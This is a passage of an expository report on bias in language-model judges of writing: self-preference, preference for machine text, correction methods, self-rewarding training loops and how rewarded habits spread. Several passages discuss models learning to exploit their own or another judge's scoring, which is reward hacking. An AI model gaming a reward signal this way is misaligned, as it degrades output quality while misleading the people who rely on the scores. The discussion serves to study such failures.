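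On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own bad answers 54.1% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than for other models' bad answers. A small Llama model voted for its own bad answers 30.6% of the time, but it voted for other models' bad answers even more often, so the 30.6% is not evidence of self-preference. Seven of the eleven judges were no more lenient toward their own answers than toward other models' answers on these problems.

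The paper describes its best-known figure, 89.6%, in conflicting ways. According to the abstract, 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which seems to mean that most of the self-preference survives the comparison. But according to the summary for general readers, the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances, and according to the conclusion, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control.

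The control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 68% on truthfulness questions and 99% on mathematics, with translation and general instructions in between. The 89.6% is therefore best understood as the share of the total amount of measured self-preference, not of cases or judges, that disappears once the judge's treatment of other models' bad answers is subtracted. Many findings can remain statistically significant even when most of the total disappears, because a small remainder can still be distinguishable from zero. On translation, for example, one Qwen model's self-preference fell from 31.0 points to 3.1 but remained significant.

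This control can't detect a preference for machine text, because both bad answers come from machines. A judge that overrated all machine writing would overrate both equally, and the subtraction would remove the effect. For open-ended tasks, the researchers also used other language models to decide which answer was better, so any preference those models shared with the judge could affect the result.

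### Subtracting a reference verdict

*Beyond the Surface* measures self-preference on open-ended tasks by subtracting a reference win rate from the win rate a judge gives itself. The reference is the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In a check on 100 instructions, people agreed with these reference verdicts 74% of the time, and the overall win rates differed by at most three points.

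Subtracting the reference win rate from the win rate a judge gives itself can change whether the judge appears to favor its own answers. By the reference win rate of 54.5%, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its answers when it gave them a win rate of 52.3% against those of a large Llama model. Comparing only the two judges would have suggested that Qwen was slightly biased toward itself, because the Llama model gave the Qwen answers 50.0%.

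But an unskilled judge can score high under this method without being biased. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points for self-preference when paired with a large Llama model. If its answers deserved to win 5% of the time, a judge that chose at random would pick them 50% of the time and score 45 points.

The same problem affects an experiment on style. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and self-preference fell. The table shows two of their examples, in which a small model judges its own answers against those of a larger model from the same family.

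| Judge and answers | Judge's win rate for itself | Reference win rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 49.5% | 30.8% | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attractive style | 49.8% | 42.6% | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 40.7% | 32.3% | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, humorous style | 49.5% | 43.6% | 5.9 |

The Llama judge chose its own answers about half the time both before and after the rewriting. The gap between its preference for those answers and the reference judges' preference shrank because the reference judges favored the answers more once DeepSeek had rewritten them. The Qwen judge chose its own answers more often after the rewriting. These examples don't show that a shared style made either judge fairer.

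### What carries over to fiction

Parts of a story can be checked, such as whether a character who died in chapter two speaks in chapter five. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about persuasive essays, which contain factual claims and logical steps as well as style. Few people would dispute that a judge is biased if it excuses a continuity error in a machine-written story but not in a human-written one.

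Voice and emotional force have no answer key, so the best available substitute is the majority verdict of several experts who read blind. Using that verdict, researchers could apply the method of Roytburg and colleagues to stories. They would take stories that experts consider poor and check whether a judge rates its own more leniently than another model's. Adding equally poor human stories would also test for a preference for machine text.

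Chae and colleagues' study of story-requirement lists shows why such controls matter. Kimi K2.6 favored its own lists over other models' lists by the widest margin, but nearly every judge ranked Kimi's lists among the best. Two of the ten judges also gave inflated scores and hardly distinguished good lists from bad ones, which added to the apparent self-preference.

### A worked test for a fiction judge

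In a hypothetical test comparing a language-model judge with experts, each of 200 pairs contains one human story and one machine story. Three experts read each pair blind, and their majority chooses the machine story in 80 pairs (40%). The judge chooses it in 140 (70%).

| | Judge chooses machine | Judge chooses human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts choose machine | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Experts choose human | 70 | 50 | 120 |
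| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge's excess is 30 percentage points. If the two rates were independent, the standard error of the excess would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

This gives a 95% interval of about 21 to 39 points. But the experts and the judge read the same pairs, so a better calculation uses the pairs on which they disagree. In 70 of these only the judge chose the machine story, and in 10 only the experts did:

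$$\frac{\sqrt{70 + 10 - (70 - 10)^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.039$$

The interval narrows to about 22 to 38 points. Both calculations treat the pairs as independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger if ten writers supplied all 200 human stories.

Lack of skill can't explain the whole excess. A judge that chose at random would pick the machine story 50% of the time, 10 points above the experts' rate. A judge that applied the experts' criteria with some random error would fall between 40% and 50%. The remaining 20 points must come from a real difference between the judge's criteria and the experts'.

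The result also depends on how closely the stories in each pair match. Both should follow the same premise and be about the same length, and the experts and the judge should read the same version in the same language. An editor should correct spelling and formatting that reveal the author but don't affect the story. None of the human stories should be in a model's training data, since a judge might remember their reputation. The judge should see each pair in both orders.

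The stories don't need to be equally good, because the experts' choices already measure the difference in quality. Researchers also shouldn't match the stories on everything they can measure. If they matched on perplexity, any excess that came from predictability would disappear, and the judge would look fairer than it is on ordinary stories. Matching on perplexity makes sense in a follow-up that compares the excess with and without that matching.

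Even a well-matched test doesn't show what causes the excess. The judge may favor detail, smooth sentences, predictability or hopeful endings. The size of the excess also depends on which readers the judge is compared with. In the experiment with 50 authors' styles, general readers chose passages by prompted chatbots 57% of the time, so this judge's excess over readers like those would be only 13 points.

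Detecting self-preference would take more than one machine author. Suppose researchers add authors and find an excess of 36 points for the judge's own stories and 30 for an unrelated model's. The 6-point difference suggests self-preference, since the other 30 points also appear for the unrelated model. At the level of disagreement in the table, a study would need roughly 1,350 pairs per author to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference, so a small self-preference is much harder to establish than a large preference for machine text.

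### Pulling judges toward their average

Expert readers are expensive, so several proposed corrections are designed to work without them. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Elo, the rating system used in chess. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and an unexpected result moves more points. Normally, a fixed number called K limits how many points a single comparison can move.

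UDA uses a small neural network that sets the Elo K-factor for each comparison and replaces the plain win or loss with a number between 0 and 1. The network's inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If a judge tends to favor answers that resemble its own, the network can learn to make those wins count for less. Training uses no human labels and pulls each judge's ratings toward the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

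Ten models served as both authors and judges. On 100 prompts that its network had not seen in training, UDA raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81 and reduced the spread between judges by 63%. However, simply averaging the ten judges' unadjusted ratings worked better, with a correlation of 0.89. All these correlations come from ratings of only ten models.

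Agreement among judges can be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs describing the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more closely, but their average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below its starting value.

UDA could reduce self-preference, but it can't remove a preference for machine text that all the judges share, because the average it pulls them toward contains that preference. The researchers acknowledge that their method might even reinforce a bias held by most judges. They prove, in a simplified model, that pulling judges toward their average can't increase the total size of their errors, but the total can't fall either if every judge errs in the same direction.

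Averaging judges' scores reduces their total error when some judges overrate an author and others underrate it. Suppose three judges overrate a machine author by 20, 30 and 40 points. Replacing each score with the average gives three errors of 30, so the total error is still 90. If the errors were −20, 10 and 40, the average would be 10, and the total error, ignoring sign, would fall from 70 to 30.

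### Choosing on one quality at a time

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also avoids human labels in its main measurements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. Pairing equally good answers removes the problem of the coin-flipping judge, as long as the scores are right.

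The study measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted a baseline: how often the model chose a designated answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favored their own answers, and nine significantly favored other models' answers.

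Subtracting the baseline doesn't seem to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues say it does. When the judge compares answers by two other models, each answer takes a turn as the designated one, so a taste for length helps the designated answer in one turn and hurts it in the other. The baseline therefore mostly reflects how consistently the judge chooses when the order changes. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers would still appear to favor itself.

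One correction has the judge pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of making one overall choice. The answer that wins at least three of the five wins the comparison. A familiar style should be less likely to influence every choice when the judge has to consider each quality directly. In four models with high self-preference, the method reduced it by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so if the 31.5% is a simple average, the average drop for the other three was about 19%.

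Asking the judge for an explanation before its verdict was less reliable and sometimes increased self-preference slightly. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results once they controlled for ordinary error.

All the answers in this study came from models, so it didn't measure a preference for machine text over human text. Judging each quality separately could strengthen such a preference. If a judge prefers the machine story 60% of the time on each of five qualities, and the five choices are independent, the machine story wins on most of them 68% of the time. The Llama judge in the study of 200 short stories scored each quality in a separate request and still favored the machine stories on all eleven.

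### Panels from several model families

A panel that combines the verdicts of several judges, usually from different developers, is a sensible correction for same-family preference. If each family has equal weight, each has one judge that favors it, so the advantages largely cancel when models are compared with one another. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing the mix of judges changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to an equally weighted panel.

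Judges' biases toward their own model families don't cancel out on a mixed panel when machines compete with people, because no judge belongs to the human writers' family. Suppose a panel has four judges from different families, and each favors its own family's stories over human ones by 8 points but is otherwise fair. Averaging their scores shrinks the bias but leaves every one of those machine families with a 2-point advantage over the human writers.

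Judges from different companies also make many of the same errors, as the models grading Tang poems did. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 100 people's answers as the standard. The nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones would. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

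Using one judge from each model family didn't help. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families provided only as much information as 1.9 independent judges. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error patterns, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Newer models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on a standard set of answer pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8, though its majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading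 models (91.5% versus 93.3%). The mixed panel was more accurate on another set, about safety.

Neither study used fiction, and making the judges' errors more independent wouldn't remove a preference they share. Suppose experts choose the machine story 40% of the time, while nine judges each choose it with a probability of 70% on every pair. If the judges vote independently, their majority chooses the machine story 90% of the time. Averaging their votes would avoid this exaggeration, but the result would still be 70%.

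Some evidence suggests that model judges share a preference for machine-written text. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), judges of different sizes and families preferred machine-written news summaries to human ones, including summaries by smaller models. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of a shared habit unrelated to authorship. Model judges' ratings of a text's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A panel of such judges would agree closely about wordiness and still differ from people.

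### Using a small set of human verdicts

Correcting a preference that all the judges share requires information from outside the panel. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For fiction, that means expert-labeled pairs like the 200 in the worked test. Reward models trained on human votes also add information about human taste, though not necessarily the taste of experts.

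A small set of pairs judged by experts can be used to correct a judge's results on more stories of the same kind. In the worked test, experts preferred the machine story in half of the pairs where the judge chose it (70 of 140) and in one-sixth of the pairs where the judge chose the human story (10 of 60). If the judge chooses the machine story in 80% of new pairs, the estimated share in which experts would prefer it is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/6, or about 43%.

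This calculation fails if the new stories come from a much better model, because experts would then agree with more of the judge's choices of the machine story. A different calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. In the worked test, the judge chose the machine story in 87.5% of the pairs where experts did (70 of 80) and in 58.3% of the pairs where they didn't (70 of 120). At those rates, the judge would choose machine stories 80% of the time overall only if experts preferred them in about 74% of pairs.

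The two estimates, 43% and 74%, use the same 200 labels and the same new verdicts. Only new expert readings can show which is more accurate, so each new author needs some human judging. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that if a model judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. In that case, an evaluation that needs 200 expert verdicts without a model judge would still need at least 100 with one.

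## What happens when a model is trained on its own judgments of writing

When a judge's scores are used as the *reward signal* in training, any bias in those scores can change how the model writes. In *self-rewarding training*, the model produces that signal by judging its own outputs, so the writer and the judge share the same preferences and errors.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method. They used Llama 2 70B and trained it for general chat, not fiction, but the same steps would work with story premises as prompts:

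1. The model writes four answers to each prompt.
2. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
3. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a pair, unless their scores are tied.
4. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one and limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

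The new model is then both writer and judge in the next round. Yuan and colleagues ran the loop twice, first on 3,964 pairs and then on 6,942.

GPT-4 compared the successive models on 256 prompts. The model from the first round beat its starting point 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7% of the time, and the model from the second round beat the first 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5% of the time. The rest were ties. The researchers also compared answers to 50 of the prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too found that later models did better.

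The judge also improved, but mostly before the loop began. The researchers first gave the model 1,630 examples of judging that matched human rankings, which raised its agreement with people on pairs of answers from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-judgment added only another three points, so much of the improvement came from human judgments, even though the method was designed to need few of them.

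The answers also more than doubled in average length over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have affected the results and that they don't know whether the model was learning to exploit its own scoring. Their judging instructions would also suit fiction poorly. An answer earned its fourth point for being "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so a story in a convincingly human voice could miss that point.

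### How a mild taste for predictable text can grow

Suppose a judge has a mild taste for predictable text. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes story y at the start of a round, and q(y) the story's quality. The judge's score is q(y) + λ log p(y), where λ is the strength of the taste. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that earn a high average score, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model:

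$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,[q(y)+\lambda\log p(y)]\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

Both sums contain log p(y), so they combine into one:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)^{1+\lambda/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}}$$

This is largest when π(y) is proportional to the expression under it in the fraction, which gives the best new policy:

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;p(y)^{1+\lambda/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

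Two equally good stories keep their original proportions if λ is zero, but if λ is positive, the exponent is greater than 1 and the more likely story becomes more common relative to the other.

Suppose a model can write only two stories, both equally good, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The odds of the first are 1.5 to 1. If λ/β is 0.2, one round raises those odds to 1.5^1.2, or about 1.63 to 1, so the first story's probability rises to 62%.

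The favored story's share after ten rounds, given in the table, depends on whether the judge changes and which model the penalty uses as its starting point.

| The penalty measures distance from | Judge stays fixed | Judge updated each round |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 62% | 62% |
| The previous round's model | 77% | 92% |

In the bottom right cell, each round raises the current odds to the power 1.2. After ten rounds the total exponent is 1.2¹⁰, or 6.19, and the odds are about 12.3 to 1. If the judge keeps using the original probabilities, each round adds only 0.2 to the exponent, which reaches 3 after ten rounds, for odds of 3.4 to 1. The odds in the top row barely change because the penalty pulls every round back toward the original 60%. Keeping the penalty tied to the original model therefore prevents more narrowing than keeping the judge fixed.

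A judge's preference for predictable text can also make a model less likely to produce the better of two stories. Suppose β is 1, λ is 0.2 and the less likely story is better by 0.05 on the judge's scale. Without the preference, ten rounds of training would raise that story's share from 40% to 52%. With it, and with both the judge and the starting point updated each round, the share falls to 23%. The better story becomes dominant in the long run only if its lead in quality is greater than λ times the logarithm of the initial odds against it. In this example, that threshold is about 0.08.

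The calculation assumes that training finds the exact optimum every round, that λ/β never changes and that no new human writing enters the loop. Real models can write a vast number of stories. The calculation also simplifies the form of the judge's taste. Every extra token lowers the probability of a whole text, so a judge that rewarded this probability would favor short answers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the answers grew longer. A judge that rewards low perplexity wouldn't favor short answers in this way, because perplexity is an average per token.

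The size of λ for fiction is also uncertain. Tutone and colleagues found lower scores for less predictable stories, but the small models that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested showed little or no preference for predictable ones. If λ is close to zero, this mechanism has little effect.

Human ratings can have the same effect. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for training on human preferences. In 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated equally correct, the raters considered the more predictable answer more helpful. The paper estimates the equivalent of λ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model was used to measure predictability. Part of this may be a reasonable preference for clear writing, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity. The estimates use average probabilities per token, so they can't simply replace λ in the two-story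 example.

### When the likeliest answer is the right one

In mathematics, the same concentration on likely answers can be useful. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls it *sharpening*. In the paper's main case, the reward is the log-probability the original model assigns to an answer. This corresponds to q = 0 and λ = 1 in the formula above, so the exponent is 1 + 1/β. As the penalty gets weaker, the model moves toward always giving its single most likely answer.

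Huang and colleagues tested the idea by drawing 50 answers to each problem and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often produced more correct answers than the usual method of choosing the most probable token at each step. The two methods can give different results because an improbable first step can still lead to a probable complete answer. Correct answers to mathematics problems tended to have higher probabilities, so sharpening helped retrieve information already in the model. The researchers point out that it can't add new information.

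The two-story example differs from their setup because it repeats the process. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the repeated case, in which both the judge and the starting point are updated every round. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that repetition can help a model recover from starting with little confidence in any answer, and that the effect of this poor start shrinks exponentially.

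But under this theory, a model succeeds if it gives its own most likely answer a probability above one half, whether or not that answer is good. The two-story model therefore succeeds before training starts, at 60%, and looks even better at 92%, although its stories haven't improved. The theory explains why the loop settles down, but whether it settles on something good depends on how often the most likely answer is good. In arithmetic that may be most of the time, but a story can be likely simply because it resembles thousands of others.

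Even in arithmetic, training a model on the answers it is most confident in can reinforce its mistakes. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) measures how far rewards based on a model's own answers differ from the correct rewards. One common rule rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose 60% of its attempts at a problem agree on the same wrong answer, 20% are right and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. The rule rewards the 60% and gives the correct 20% nothing, so 80% of the rewards are wrong. In the paper's experiments, errors of this kind built up in rewards from a single model, which increasingly overrewarded wrong answers. Researchers can detect these errors in arithmetic by checking an answer key, which doesn't exist for fiction.

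### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a rewarded stylistic habit spreading. After launching GPT-5.1, the company noticed that its models were increasingly mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

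The source was a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for enthusiasm and playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response, on average, as other responses. OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks and found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to be higher for outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for those without.

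The habit then appeared in answers that had nothing to do with the personality. As creature words became more common under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive verbal habit.
3. The model produces the habit more often.
4. Its outputs become examples for a later stage of training.
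5. The model becomes even more likely to repeat the habit.

OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures.

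The reward in this case favored a style that OpenAI had asked for, not the model's own fiction, and the account doesn't say whether a model judge calculated it. The case is still relevant because a small bias in the reward spread well beyond the rewarded answers, and the model's own outputs carried it into later training. A judge that slightly favors a stock phrase or a hopeful ending could start the same process in stories. That would be harder to notice than goblins in coding answers, because many stories already end with a reconciliation.

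### Gains from training with a judge

Researchers have used model judges to train several creative-writing models, with some good results. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions. Their judge was a language model that marked each greeting as good or bad. They refined this judge by analyzing its mistakes and by having another model write difficult bad examples.

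The table shows the share of greetings that the judge and human experts considered excellent.

| Writer | Judge, common occasions | Experts, common occasions | Judge, other occasions | Experts, other occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.0% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| Trained to imitate examples | 92.6% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| Trained with the judge | 96.6% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 92.4% |

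The experts' evaluations showed almost as much improvement as the judge's. For common occasions, the judge's figure rose by 40.6 points and the experts' by 37.4. If the model had learned mainly to exploit the judge, the experts' figure would have risen much less than the judge's.

Imitating examples produced most of the gain, though, and training with the judge beat imitation by only five or six points. A greeting is short and has a conventional purpose, so there is less to get wrong than in a story. Rating greetings one at a time also can't show whether they have all become alike.

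*Rewarding Creativity* comes closer to testing a model that rewards its own fiction, because the judge and the writer are both Qwen models. The writer, a 72-billion-parameter model, continued stories from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far. It wrote a group of continuations for each outline, and the judge compared the group with one of them chosen at random. Continuations that beat it earned a reward of +1, and the others earned −1.

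Human annotators then compared the results for 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained writer in 72.4% of comparisons with its starting version, and the starting version in 17.5%. The trained writer won 59.1% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 25.4%. Training with a judge from the writer's own model family can therefore improve its writing in ways that readers value.

This Qwen model had been trained on story pairs labeled by professional screenwriters and on pairs where several leading models agreed, so its judgments did not simply reflect its original preferences. Its best version matched the screenwriters' choices 68.3% of the time on a separate test, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

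The quality of the judge affected the stories. Another version of the writer was trained with a simpler judge, which scored each story without explaining the score and agreed with the screenwriters only about 54% of the time. The rest of the training was the same, but annotators preferred the writer trained with the better judge 62.7% of the time. A third comparison, using an untrained Qwen judge, would have shown how much the screenwriters' labels contributed.

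### Winning more often with fewer kinds of story

Training can raise the scores a judge gives a model's stories while making those stories more alike. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on 25,000 highly rated stories from the WritingPrompts forum. They then rewarded the model whenever Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred the model's story to a human one for the same premise.

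To measure variety, they had GPT-5.5 classify 200 stories by 15 features, including genre, tone, pacing and the amount of dialogue. They then compared the distribution of each feature with its distribution in human stories. For example, if 40% of human stories are hopeful, 30% dark and 30% comic, while the model's are 90%, 5% and 5%, the differences are 50, 25 and 25 points. Half their sum gives a distance of 50 points, the share of the model's stories that would need a different tone to match the human distribution.

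When the model was trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its stories won more comparisons but covered a narrower range of features and moved further from human stories. Gemini and Llama come from different companies, so self-preference isn't needed to explain the narrowing. If one kind of story beats the human version slightly more often than other kinds do, training will favor it regardless of the judge.

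Damani and colleagues countered this with a second model, a *discriminator*, which learns to tell the writer's stories from human ones. A story that loses to the human version still gets no reward. If it wins, its reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so if the writer begins to overuse a plot, the discriminator can treat that plot as a sign of machine writing, and stories that use it will get lower rewards.

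With this method, the writer's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, and its stories were more varied and more like human ones than those of a writer trained with the judge alone. GPT-5.5 decided the final comparisons, which makes it less likely that the gain came only from learning what the training judge scores highly. But GPT-5.5 also classified the features, and no human readers took part. The discriminator read only short descriptions of the stories, so it could penalize a repeated plot more easily than a repeated phrase.

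*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared DIVLM, a story-writing model trained with a reward for diversity, with models trained by two other methods. For each of 30 prompts, three people read a set of five stories by the same model and scored the set for quality and diversity. DIVLM came first on both, so a model doesn't have to give up quality to gain diversity.

One of the other models, DDPO, did worse on diversity when people judged it than on the automatic measure. The paper suggests that readers are reluctant to call a set of stories diverse when the stories are bad. An automatic reward for variety may give full credit to stories that are bad in different ways.

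It may also be possible to recover some of a model's lost variety without more training. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several responses and their probabilities instead of a single response. For creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The model could apparently still write stories that training had made rare.

No model in these experiments learned to write fiction from its own judgments without human help. The gains came from using judges that people had helped train or refine, and the clearest evidence of narrowing came from using a judge made by another company. The experiments show that a model judge can be useful for training, but they don't measure the added effect of self-preference.

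### When the examiner is related to the teacher

Using a different model for the final test doesn't guarantee an independent result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge evaluates a student model that learned from a model related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers and had the three large models compare the resulting students.

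Their leakage score compares the win rate that a student gets from its teacher with the one it gets from the other teacher in the pair. For one student, it is

$$\frac{\text{win rate from own teacher}-\text{win rate from other teacher}}{\text{win rate from own teacher}+\text{win rate from other teacher}}$$

and the researchers average this over the two students. If a student wins 62% of the time when its teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, the score is 24%. Both judges read the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality can't produce the score.

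For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. It was also high for Llama and Gemini but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so every large score involves Gemini. A bias in Gemini alone could produce this pattern, as could a taste that GPT-4o and Llama share. The score shows that two judges disagree in favor of their own students, but not which of them is wrong.

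The researchers then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

How the students learned mattered just as much. Students that imitated a teacher's answers scored 23.6%. When the teacher only chose between pairs of the student's answers, as in the self-rewarding loop, the score was 5.2%. A model apparently picks up more of another model's habits by imitating its answers than by learning from its choices. Repeated rounds of learning from the teacher's choices could raise the 5.2% score, but this experiment used only one round.

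The judges couldn't reliably recognize their students' work. GPT-4o, for example, identified its student in 52.0% of pairs. But the answers carried traces of their origin, since a small classifier could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82.4% of the time. In a follow-up, rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

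Li and colleagues found more leakage on subjective questions, including writing, than on mathematics. Their prompts came from general chatbot tests, so the figures may not apply to stories, but the problem does. If a developer trains a model on Claude's stories and has a Claude model grade the results, a higher grade could mean better fiction or just more of Claude's habits. Human readers who don't know where the stories came from can tell the two apart.

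### Rewards that come from readers

Another way to avoid the loop is to learn the reward from people's choices. Fein and colleagues did this in LitBench with votes from the WritingPrompts forum. They trained small *reward models* on 43,827 pairs of human stories to predict which story in a pair people will prefer. The best of these models agreed with new votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best unmodified judge.

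Their simplest kind of reward model gives each story a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{readers prefer A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two stories with equal scores each have a 50% probability of winning the vote, and a story with a one-point lead has a 73% probability. Training adjusts the scores so that the stories people voted for get high probabilities.

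Raw votes would have been misleading training data, partly because older posts have had longer to collect them. The researchers therefore used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar totals, then removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time reached only about 65%. Another, trained on more than a million pairs that accounted for posting time but not length, reached 70% and strongly favored longer stories.

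The filtered votes seem to reflect more than popularity. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a surprising joke, while many losing ones felt dry or confusing. The votes still show the taste of one forum, and an expert might want something else from a story.

Votes on human stories may be a poor guide to machine stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. In blind comparisons, 46 online readers preferred its top pick to its bottom pick 56.4% of the time, a small margin for the best and worst of 64 stories. The stories may have been much alike, or the reward model may have learned to spot differences that matter less in chatbot prose.

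Learning from human preferences doesn't automatically remove a preference for machine text either. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models often favored machine stories over human ones. It also introduced StoryReward, a reward model trained on human-written stories and real readers' preferences, which generally chose better stories when picking one from several candidates. Training a model to write stories that StoryReward scores highly would be a harder test than choosing among finished ones, because thousands of rounds of training would reward the model for finding whatever StoryReward still gets wrong.
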